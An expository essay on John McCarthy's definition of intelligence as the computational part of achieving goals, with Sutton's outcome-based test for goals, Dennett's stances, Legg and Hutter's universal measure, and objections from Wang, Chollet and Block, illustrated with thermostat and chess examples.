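# Intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals, and when goals describe a system better than mechanisms do

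## The definition, its source and its terms

One of the shortest definitions of intelligence comes from John McCarthy (1927–2011), the American computer scientist who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he described intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards), explained what it means to have a goal. In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), he proposed that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through the outcomes it brings about than through its inner workings. Together, the two statements bring a person, a chess program and a household thermostat under one concept. They also draw on an older debate in the philosophy of mind,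 especially the work of Daniel Dennett, from whom Sutton borrowed a term.

### Where McCarthy's sentence comes from

McCarthy wrote his definition for lay readers, in a question-and-answer article. He last revised the article on 12 November 2007, but the April 2000 version, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), already has the definition word for word. McCarthy (1998) deposited a preprint under the same title in February of that year.

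In the article, an imaginary questioner asks what AI is, and then what intelligence is. McCarthy replies with his definition and adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. The questioner then asks for a solid definition that does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence. McCarthy answers "Not yet," because researchers cannot yet characterize in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. His definition does not mention human beings, but the word "computational" leaves open which computations count, and without a general theory the obvious examples come from people. McCarthy also declines to sort machines into intelligent and unintelligent. He calls programs "somewhat intelligent" when they perform impressively on tasks whose mechanisms researchers understand well.

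McCarthy's earlier definition required more. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered a purely behavioural definition, on which a machine is intelligent if it solves problems that require intelligence in humans, but set it aside as vague. They instead required an intelligent entity to have an adequate model of the world, to be clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, to get further information when necessary, and to perform such tasks "as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit". A thermostat fails that test because it can answer hardly any questions. The later definition keeps the goals but doesn't explicitly require a world model, so it can admit much simpler systems.

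In between, McCarthy began his draft note *Defining intelligence* (1983) by remarking that defining intelligence is "not very fruitful" for AI, because the field has to identify a collection of mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching and learning from experience, and analyse them separately. He still tried to define it, writing that an intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes about its situation and good at deciding what to do, assuming that it "has" "goals". He put quotation marks around terms that he was describing together and that connect with behaviour only as a group. In the article for lay readers he dropped the quotation marks, but he still didn't explain what it means to have a goal.

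McCarthy was firmer about what kind of thing could be intelligent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), his interviewer, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, and McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He said people relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

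### Sutton's addition

Sutton thought McCarthy's sentence was one of the best definitions anyone had given, and liked that it allowed for degrees and varieties of intelligence. He granted that it would disappoint readers looking for an ultimate "true intelligence", and thought it should. He still had to explain what achieving goals means, and how to tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to. His answer was that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms", where understanding means prediction and control. He gave the same two-sentence definition in a 2020 journal commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. In both places his version of McCarthy's sentence omits the closing words "in the world".

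A reader can accept either of the two sentences without the other. McCarthy's sentence defines intelligence without defining goals, so a psychologist can agree with it while believing that a goal is a state inside the head that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention. Sutton's sentence gives a test for whether a system has a goal. Someone could use that test to conclude that a heating system has a goal and still reserve the word "intelligent" for creatures that reason or learn.

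Together, the two sentences seem to make intelligence depend on an observer, though neither does so alone. If a system has a goal only relative to an observer, then its ability to achieve goals would also be relative to an observer. McCarthy's sentence does not require goals to depend on an observer, but Sutton accepts that they do, arguing that a thermostat has a goal for the home-owner and none for the repairman.

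This report calls the two sides of Sutton's comparison goal-based and mechanistic descriptions. A goal-based description predicts a system's behaviour from the outcome the system tends to bring about, and often from what the system takes to be true. A mechanistic description predicts the behaviour from the system's parts, their states and the rules for how they change. The observer is whoever describes the system, and has particular knowledge, computing power and questions to answer.

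### One thermostat, two descriptions

Take a thermostat with a setting of 20 °C. It switches the heat on when the room cools to 19 °C, one degree below the setting, and off when the room warms to 21 °C, one degree above. Otherwise it leaves the heat as it is. With T for the temperature of the room and s for the setting, the rule is:

- if T ≤ s − 1, heat on;
- if T ≥ s + 1, heat off;
- if T lies between those limits, no change.

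The last line means that the present temperature does not always determine whether the furnace is burning. At 20 °C, the furnace is burning if the last limit the room reached was 19 °C, and idle if it was 21 °C. The gap between the limits keeps the furnace from switching on and off every few seconds.

Sutton's 2001 note *Mind Is About Information* describes an old-fashioned thermostat by its parts. The air temperature slightly moves a piece of metal, the metal tips a small lump of mercury, and the mercury triggers a fire in the furnace. In such devices the metal is typically a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as the temperature changes. Mercury conducts electricity and closes a circuit when it rolls to one end of its glass bulb. Nothing in this description refers to a comfortable room. A repairman can use it to predict that a broken wire between the bulb and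 the furnace will leave the house cold however far the metal bends.

The goal-based description is much shorter: the thermostat keeps the room at about 20 °C. A homeowner who knows only this can predict what the temperature will be tomorrow evening and that the furnace will burn more if somebody opens a window. Predicting whether the furnace will be burning at exactly nine o'clock requires knowing the switching rule, the furnace's present state and how fast the house loses heat.

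### Feedback

The short description works because of feedback. A system has feedback when its output changes the quantity it senses, and that quantity in turn changes the output. Here the furnace warms the air, the air bends the metal, and the metal controls the furnace. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response counteracts the deviation, turning the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In positive feedback the response adds to the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

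Suppose the room loses 1 °C an hour and the furnace, when it burns, adds 3 °C an hour, for a net gain of 2 °C. With the heat off, the room takes two hours to cool from 21 °C to 19 °C. It then takes one hour to warm back up, so the furnace burns for one hour in three. If somebody opens a window and the loss doubles to 2 °C an hour, the room cools in one hour and warms in two, so the furnace burns for two hours in three. The room still stays between 19 °C and 21 °C, although no part of the thermostat detects open windows.

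A timer that runs the same furnace for one hour in every three can produce exactly the same temperatures as the thermostat while the window is shut. Once the window is open, the room gains 3 °C and loses 6 °C in each three-hour cycle, so it cools by an average of one degree an hour while the timer keeps to the same schedule. (A real room loses heat more slowly as it cools, so it would settle at some lower temperature.) The thermostat would also fail to keep the room warm if the loss rose above 3 °C an hour. The furnace would run without a break and the room would still get colder, contrary to what we would predict from the goal-based description.

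In the same 2001 note, Sutton wrote that the essence of purpose is varying the means to reach a fixed end. He credited the idea to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 contrasted an air bubble with a frog. A bubble rising through water stays trapped under an inverted jar, while a frog keeps trying things until it finds a way around the jar. A thermostat falls between them, since it varies how long the furnace burns but cannot vary anything else.

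### Dennett's three stances

Sutton took the word "stance", for the attitude an observer adopts towards a system, from the American philosopher Dennett. In the early 1970s, Dennett distinguished three stances and illustrated them with a chess-playing computer. Each is a strategy for prediction, and an observer can apply all three to the same machine. Suppose a small chess computer shows its moves on a display, and its opponent has left a rook undefended as bait. If the computer takes the rook, it will lose its queen five moves later.

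An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who knew the electrical state of every circuit in a chess computer could in principle calculate which parts of its display would light up next, and so predict its move without knowing that it was a move or that chess exists. Nobody predicts chess computers this way in practice, because the calculation is far too long. The physical stance is useful when something breaks or runs down. For example, an observer can predict that if the battery voltage falls too low for the processor, the display will go dark, whatever the position on the board.

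An observer taking the design stance ignores the electronics and assumes that the system works as its makers designed it, just as a person who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven. Many chess programs choose a move by searching through the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scoring the positions at the end, and picking the move with the best result against strong replies. Even Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not search to the end of the game, as Sutton points out, and relied on a scoring function that people had tuned. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* McCarthy put the speed needed to beat a champion by such methods at 200 million positions a second. Suppose the small computer looks only three moves ahead and scores a position by counting the pieces. An observer who knows this will predict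 that it takes the rook, because its search stops before the loss of the queen.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. A person playing the chess computer supposes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position. If only one legal move prevents checkmate on the next turn, this person will predict that move in a few seconds, without knowing the program. The response to the baited rook is harder to predict. A rational player who saw the trap would leave the rook alone, so an observer who assumes the computer sees five moves ahead will wrongly predict that it does the same. To predict the move correctly from the intentional stance, the observer has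 to suppose that the computer does not see the trap, and only experience of its play or some knowledge of its design could justify that.

Dennett's three stances do not match Sutton's two ways of understanding a system exactly. The physical stance relies on the most detailed kind of mechanistic description, and the intentional stance relies on a goal-based description that also includes beliefs and rationality. The design stance can use either kind of description. A programmer who predicts a move from the search procedure uses a mechanistic description, whereas the owner of the alarm clock may predict what it will do knowing only what it is for. Sutton's test also requires less than the intentional stance. "It keeps the room at about 20 °C" is a useful prediction about a thermostat that doesn't credit it with beliefs. McCarthy, however, was willing to say that thermostats have a few beliefs.

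### The questions that the definition raises

On a very cold night, a house with a large furnace may stay at 20 °C when a house with an identical thermostat and a small furnace does not. The first house is better able to achieve the goal, but it would be strange to call its heating more intelligent. McCarthy's definition should exclude this difference, because it counts only the "computational" part of the ability to achieve goals. Applying the definition requires some way to separate that part from what the furnace and walls contribute.

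Whether a system has a goal is also open to dispute. The home-owner finds it useful to treat the thermostat as having one, and the repairman does not. If usefulness decides whether it has a goal, it is unclear whether either could be mistaken, or what would settle a disagreement between two observers who want to know the same thing.

It is also unclear how far down the scale reaches. McCarthy allowed intelligence to "some machines", while Sutton said that a person, a thermostat, a chess-playing program and a corporation all achieve goals, in various senses and to various degrees. In his 2001 note, he observed that one could describe even a rock as choosing to do nothing, but only by supposing that its purpose is to sit still. That supposition predicts the behavior of an undisturbed rock very well. Sutton's later test may still exclude the rock, because it requires a description in terms of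 goals to be more useful than a mechanistic one, and for a rock the mechanistic description is just as short.

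## What counts as the computational part of an ability

People and machines achieve goals partly through strength, equipment, money and luck. The word "computational" in McCarthy's definition of intelligence excludes these factors, such as the difference a larger furnace makes to heating a house, so anyone applying the definition needs a way to discount them.

### Money and luck

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Luke Muehlhauser imagines Bill Gates giving him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve far more, in far more situations, than he could the day before, but he doubts that anyone would say his intelligence had increased. He therefore measures intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many kinds of environment, divided by the resources it uses.

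Dividing achievement by resources can overcorrect. If a woman increases her yearly spending on her projects from ten thousand dollars to ten billion, her score falls unless she achieves a million times as much, even though she plans and reasons exactly as before. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) raises a similar objection to scoring intelligence by efficiency. It argues that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

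McCarthy's phrase suggests a different correction, which is to make the resources equal. If two people each start with ten billion dollars and attempt the same task, any difference in their results cannot come from the money.

Success could still come from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player is answering yes. Unknown to the players, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

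"Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the players knew. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed, whether or not they do. Replaying the game would not remove this kind of luck, because the questioner always shoots in the thirteenth round. An observer has to see how well the same way of choosing works in many different games. In most of them, a pattern that has held for twelve rounds will hold for a thirteenth.

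### Where the equipment ends

In Sutton's 2001 account of the thermostat, the metal and the mercury reduce large physical events to small ones. The physical quantities between the air and the fire are tiny, and what matters is which way they go. He thought brains work in much the same way. The sense organs convert strong forces into slight differences in nerve firing, those differences interact, and the muscles amplify the result into limb movements. Sutton called the middle stage information processing. It is as physical as the other stages, but an observer can often learn more by following the differences than the energy.

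Sutton also offered what he called a cartoon view, in which a mind sits behind a panel with lights for what comes in and buttons for what goes out. The panel is a convenient place to separate computation from equipment. A system's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has sensed into what it does, which in this picture means connecting the lights to the buttons. A change to the system belongs to the computational part if it alters which button the system presses after a given series of lights, and to the equipment if it alters what happens when the button is pressed.

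A bigger furnace is therefore equipment. So is a more precise thermometer, because it changes what the lights show. Replacing the mercury switch with an electronic circuit that follows the same rule doesn't change the policy. A faster processor is a less obvious case because somebody has to buy it and plug it in, but its speed is computational on this way of drawing the line. It lets a chess program find moves within its three minutes that it would otherwise have missed, so the program presses different buttons after the same lights. Someone who wants to compare two chess programs, rather than two chess machines, can run both on the same processor.

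### The fixed-body test

The test for the computational part is then simple to state: hold the body, the surroundings and the goal fixed, change only the policy, and see how much the success changes. If S(b, e, π) stands for the success of policy π in body b and surroundings e, the advantage of policy π₂ over policy π₁ is

S(b, e, π₂) − S(b, e, π₁).

Suppose an owner tries controllers A and B, each with a strong heater and a weak one, and records how much of the winter the room stays in the right temperature range. The figures are invented.

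| | Controller A | Controller B | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heater | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Weak heater | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

B might do better than A because it starts the heater before the evening cold sets in, while A waits until the room is too cold. With a strong heater, A makes up for its late start in a few minutes, but with a weak one it needs hours. Without a heater, the two controllers would do equally badly.

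No single share of the success belongs to computation, because the controller and the heater produce the result jointly, as length and width produce the area of a rectangle. Replacing controller A with B and the weak heater with the strong one raises the time in range from 50% to 98%, whichever the owner replaces first. The controller adds 20 of those 48 points if it is replaced first and 8 if it is replaced second, and the heater adds the rest. Averaging the two orders would credit the controller with 14 points. That is a fair way to divide credit, but B's actual advantage over A is 20 points with the weak heater and 8 with the strong one.

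The figures support only comparisons between controllers, although McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" suggests a portion that could be measured separately. B does better than A with both heaters, so an observer can call B's policy more intelligent for this goal without knowing what share of B's performance comes from the policy. To score a single controller in this test, the observer has to pick something to compare it with, such as a timer or a switch that flips at random. Comparisons can also conflict. Another controller might do better than B with the strong heater and worse with the weak one, and the observer would then have to decide how much each situation counts.

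### Stating a goal as a number

The percentage of time in range is a score for how well a controller achieves the goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning score goals with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. For the house, the rule could give 1 for each minute the room is in range and 0 for every other minute. A controller's average reward is then the share of time in range, so with the strong heater, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.98.

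Whoever writes the rule has to make choices that "keep the room at about 20 °C" leaves open. Suppose the owner also cares about fuel and takes off half a point for every minute the heater burns. If the heater burns 30% of the time under A and 50% of the time under B, A averages 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and B averages 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73, so A is now the better controller. Nobody could have inferred the right rule from the controllers' behaviour, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

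In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, Sutton called reward a modern way to formulate a goal. Hanson asked whether a furnace that keeps a building warm is maximizing reward. Sutton answered that the furnace and a reward maximizer have something in common, because both involve data and an effect on the world, but that they could also be called opposites. A heating controller drives an error to zero and somebody has told it what to do, whereas a reward maximizer has to figure out what to do. In the example of the two controllers, the reward is only the owner's measure of how well they do, and neither controller receives it.

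In Legg and Hutter's framework, each signal from the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward. They wanted to set goals for agents that might not understand language, so they borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in only 32%. A player who keeps count will soon switch to guessing two, and will then earn twice as much on average as a machine that can only guess one.

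Some reinforcement learning researchers doubt that every goal can be expressed as a reward to maximize. When goals can be expressed this way, an agent's success can be added up across very different tasks.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter did that adding up. They condensed many experts' informal definitions into one, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and listed McCarthy's sentence among those closest to it. Their definition omits the word "computational", but their mathematics makes up for this by defining an agent as only a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. Muscles, furnaces and bank accounts belong to the environment. The house with the strong heater and the house with the weak heater are therefore two environments, and comparing A with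 B in either one is the fixed-body test.

They then define the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy in that environment. Using the expected reward averages out luck with dice and coins.

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long, irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight.

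The environments have to be weighted somehow, since there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that favoured formulas like that would do badly in most simple environments, so its Υ would be low. In the case of the thirteenth ten-dollar note, the weighting means that answering yes pays off on balance, because a game whose rule stays the same takes fewer bits to describe than one with an exception in round 13.

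To see how the sum works, suppose there are three environments. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the other two, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.25, and the generalist scores 0.6 × 0.40625, or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher, even though the measure is meant to capture general ability, because the simplest environment outweighs the other two together. A specialist in something complicated does much worse. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low because it can only play chess, whose rules take many bits to describe. They rank it below a very basic learning program that records what reward followed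 each action after each observation, picks the best action so far nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call the computer that fixes K the reference machine, and the definition leaves that choice open. Suppose another machine swaps the first two values of K, so the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125. The generalist still scores 0.244 and is now well ahead, although only the language for describing the environments has changed.

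Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most that length to K. Legg and Hutter say that this constant is small for reasonable machines, but in the example, changing the values of K by a single bit reversed the order of the two agents. A constant of ten bits allows a weight to change by a factor of 1,024.

A contrived reference machine can distort the scores more. We can modify any reference machine so that the one-bit program 0 produces the game of chess and any program that begins with 1 runs its remaining bits on the original machine. Chess now has K = 1 and a weight of one half. Every other environment needs one bit more than before and loses half its weight. The weights of all environments never add up to more than 1, so the others now add up to at most one half. A perfect chess player that can do nothing else therefore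 scores at least as high as any agent that earns no reward at chess, however capable it is at everything else.

This machine has the rules of chess built into it, and Legg and Hutter suggest excluding such machines by limiting the reference machine's complexity. They also expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they concede that agents' relative intelligence can depend on the machine, and that nobody had found an elegant solution. So Υ ranks policies only once someone has decided which environments count as simple.

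A defender of McCarthy can avoid the problem, because McCarthy wrote of goals "in the world". An observer could weight situations by how often they arise in the actual world instead of by program length. The ranking would then depend on facts about the world and have to change when the world did. People could also estimate it, whereas no program can calculate K in general.

### Wang's requirement of scarcity

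AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, has the highest possible value of Υ, but no computer could run it. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Pei Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which excludes AIXI. Wang means a system that has limited processing power, must respond in time, may face tasks nobody foresaw, and learns from experience.

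In a survey by the AI researchers Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), a later survey of 303 researchers, found the most agreement on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. These criteria are closer to Wang's wording than to McCarthy's. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. Surveys are good evidence of how people use the word, but they can't show which research goal is worth pursuing.

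Wang's argument against definitions based on capability is a more serious objection to McCarthy's definition. If solving any problem takes some intelligence, then AI is just automation. If only problems that need a human mind count, then each problem stops counting once a machine has solved it. Wang adds that most people do not call a sorting program or a brute-force search intelligent, even when it solves the problem perfectly.

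Suppose two controllers both keep a room in range 98% of the time. An engineer calibrated one for this house, and the other learned from experience how fast the house loses heat. Wang would credit only the controller that learned. The fixed-body test scores them equally as long as the house stays the same. If the owner knocks down a wall, the calibrated controller will have the wrong figures, while the other will adapt. Comparing the controllers across many houses will therefore reveal much of the difference Wang cares about, without making adaptation part of the definition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) also wanted task success to count for slightly more, partly because people judge animals and human experts that way.

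Legg and Hutter consider limits on resources either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition of intelligence. If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call machines built with it unintelligent because they had resources to spare. A defender of McCarthy can accept both points. Agents that achieve goals in the world nearly always lack time and information, so Wang describes the usual conditions of intelligence. The defender still has to explain the sorting program, by saying that it has a very small degree of a very narrow kind of intelligence, and that people don't call it intelligent because the degree is so small.

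### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

The calibrated controller succeeds because of the engineer. François Chollet designed his definition of intelligence around such cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so high skill may reflect the developers' effort more than the system itself. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what was built in, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Legg and Hutter quote a similar, older definition from psychology, H. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity".

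McCarthy's definition can account for speed of learning if the observer counts success from the start. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. A slow learner loses points while it learns, so the total partly measures efficiency. How much efficiency affects the total depends on how long the observer keeps counting, which McCarthy's definition also leaves open.

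The two definitions differ most in how they treat built-in knowledge. Chollet would discount the calibrated controller's success in its first minute because the engineer supplied the knowledge, while McCarthy's definition does not depend on where a policy came from. Muehlhauser's essay quotes a comparison between bees, which build hives but not dams, beavers, which build dams but not hives, and a human, who can learn to build both by watching them. Chollet's measure would give the bee little credit for the hive. A defender of McCarthy's definition can say that the bee's nervous system is doing something difficult whether the bee learned it or inherited it, and that the human is more intelligent because a human can achieve a much wider range of goals. This seems the better account of the bee, but Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how a laboratory's system will cope with tasks its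 makers did not prepare it for.

### Answers from a stored table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any definition of intelligence based on success alone. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. A judge could not tell the machine from a person, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

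No one could build a look-up table that stores a reply for every course a long conversation might take. If a judge could type any of a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns would require about 10^90 stored replies, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Legg and Hutter do not rely on the table being impossible to build. They reply that a high-scoring machine can, by definition, operate successfully in a wide range of environments, and that they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table".

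Chess endgame tables are a real case of the same kind. An endgame table lists every possible position with a small number of pieces and records the outcome under best play. The program that builds it works backwards from all the checkmates. It marks the positions from which a player can deliver one at once, then the positions in which the opponent cannot avoid those, and so on until it can mark no more. To play, a computer looks up the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the best. It doesn't need to search ahead, and it never makes a mistake. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a king and queen against a table that defended with a king and rook, an ending that masters considered an easy win. At his first attempt, he could not do it within the fifty moves the rules allow. Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.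 Researchers in Moscow finished the first complete set in 2012, and it takes up about 140 terabytes.

A table of moves and a program that finds equally good moves by searching to the end of the game get the same result on the fixed-body test when the board, pieces and goal are the same. This is because the test compares policies, and these two very different procedures carry out equally good ones.

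A defender of McCarthy could accept the tie, as Legg and Hutter do, and point out that the table's ability is narrow. With an eighth piece on the board, the computer has nothing to look up. If the players agree to change how the knight moves, the table becomes useless, while a search program needs only a new rule for generating moves and a person can adjust in minutes. This argument works for every table that anyone will ever build, because a real table covers a limited range of situations, but it fails for Block's imaginary machine within its hour of conversation, because that table contains a sensible reply to anything the judge might type.

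The alternative is to look inside the system at the procedure it uses. McCarthy spoke of calling computational *procedures* intelligent, and two procedures can differ even when they always produce the same moves. On this reading, looking up a move is a trivial procedure, and nearly all the computation took place earlier, in the program that worked backwards from the checkmates. The credit for the perfect endgame goes to that program and the people who wrote it, much as Block credited his machine's conversation to its programmers. This reading agrees better with most people's judgement of both machines, but it implies that two systems that would achieve exactly the same goals in every situation could still differ in intelligence, and that no test of what they achieve would reveal the difference.

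## McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs and goals to machines

About twenty years before he defined intelligence for lay readers, McCarthy worked on a question his definition leaves open: how to tell whether a system has goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when a person may ascribe beliefs, goals, intentions and other mental qualities to a machine. He preferred to ascribe these qualities one at a time, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds" and a machine might have one quality but lack another.

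### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief or goal to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. The ascription is useful, he says, when it helps people understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

In one of McCarthy's examples, a customer complains that a booking program knows he wants a reservation to Boston and could give him one, but won't. If the complaint were about a clerk, it would mean that the clerk had received the request, could make the booking, and had decided against it. The complaint about the program is legitimate if the same three things are true of the program. It is useful if, for example, it leads a programmer to check the part that decides on bookings rather than the part that reads requests.

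McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat but unnecessary for studying thermostats, because people understand them well without it. He wrote that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely. Some ascriptions are neither legitimate nor useful. In a draft for general readers, McCarthy (1983) called it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and bash the terminal. We can expect a person who hates someone to commit more hostile acts against that victim, but we can't expect this of the terminal.

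An ascription also has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "This thermostat wants the room at 20 °C" distinguishes the thermostat from one set to 17 °C. "This rock wants to lie still" fails the requirement because it would apply equally to every rock at every moment.

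### Six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a known program

McCarthy then took the hardest case for his view, a program whose complete listing the observer has. The observer could predict what the program will do by simulating it and its surroundings, without using the concept of belief. McCarthy still gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to such a program. A time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, can illustrate all of them. If the system won't run a user's job, McCarthy suggested, it might believe that the user doesn't want to run anything, has just had a turn, or has used up his quota, or that the job needs something unavailable.

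Three of the reasons concern prediction. First, the listing gives the system's response in every possible state, but an observer usually cannot see which state it is in. "It believes my quota is used up" may be the easiest way to express what the user has found out. Second, simulating the system could be a billion times too slow and would require information about the surroundings, such as what the other users are about to type, whereas the user can predict from the system's belief, without a computer, that his job won't run. Third, ascribing beliefs can yield general statements that no finite number of simulations could provide, for example that the system never runs a job while it believes the owner's quota is used up.

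The other three reasons concern the people who maintain the program. They may find its beliefs and goals easier to understand than the details of the listing. The designer probably thought of the program in similar terms, so someone correcting a fault can first identify a false belief, then look up how the program represents it and what caused it. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to express as a difference in belief. For example, the old version believes that a cancelled job counts against the quota, and the new version doesn't.

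McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what an observer can find out, predict and generalize. None of them depends on the program containing anything that is missing from the listing. An observer who could see the whole memory, simulate the program instantly and understand the listing at a glance would have little use for them. The reason about the designer also depends on a fact about the program's history, but that fact helps only people who find the listing hard to use.

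He made the same point by distinguishing two kinds of adequate description. He called a complete description of the universe, such as the position and velocity of every particle, metaphysically adequate. An epistemologically adequate description can express the information that somebody has. A robot looking at a cup of hot coffee through a camera could not record what it sees if it could describe liquids only by their molecules' positions and velocities. McCarthy summarized his paper as claiming that epistemologically adequate descriptions of machines, especially future intelligent ones, need mental concepts.

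Computer engineers describe machines at several levels. They combine transistors into logic circuits, build a computer's basic instructions from those circuits, and write programming languages that translate into the instructions. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the program and its data determine the result. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is not complete in this way. If we know that a woman believes it is raining and that she wants to stay dry, we still cannot tell whether she will take an umbrella or a taxi. McCarthy accepted that such descriptions of people are always highly incomplete, even if the underlying processes are fully determined.

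### Concepts that belong to an approximate theory

McCarthy blamed much of the difficulty of defining mental concepts on weak methods of definition, and he proposed two new methods. The first defines a concept within an approximate theory, which simplifies the world. The concept has meaning only within that theory and cannot be defined more precisely than the theory allows.

McCarthy's example is a skier's fall. One instructor says the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. Another says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right, although the film cannot show the turn the pupil failed to make. McCarthy argued that they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, in which they can change one quantity, leave the others alone and work out the result. He illustrated this with a small formula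 in which u depends on x, y and z. It gives u = 3 when all three are 1, and u = 5 when x is 2 and the others are still 1. Within that theory, it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5.

On a real slope, the quantities may not change separately. A skier who bends his knees may also shift his weight, and he could bend them in many slightly different ways. No single state of the world corresponds to "the same turn with bent knees", even though the instructors' theory implies a definite result for it.

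McCarthy used this to distinguish a machine's deliberate actions from things that merely happen. An output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An engineer can determine this using a theory that treats intentions as a separate component. If the engineer works from the state of every circuit instead, many different changes to the circuits could count as changing the intention, and they may lead to different outputs. McCarthy wrote that a useful concept such as deliberate action "may seem to vanish if examined too closely".

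This way of defining concepts separates disagreements within a theory from disagreements about whether to accept it. Within the theory of skiing, people can often settle whether bent knees would have prevented the fall. The evidence for the theory itself includes many other falls and successful turns. Likewise, two engineers can agree on what a program would have done with a different goal while disagreeing about whether programs have goals.

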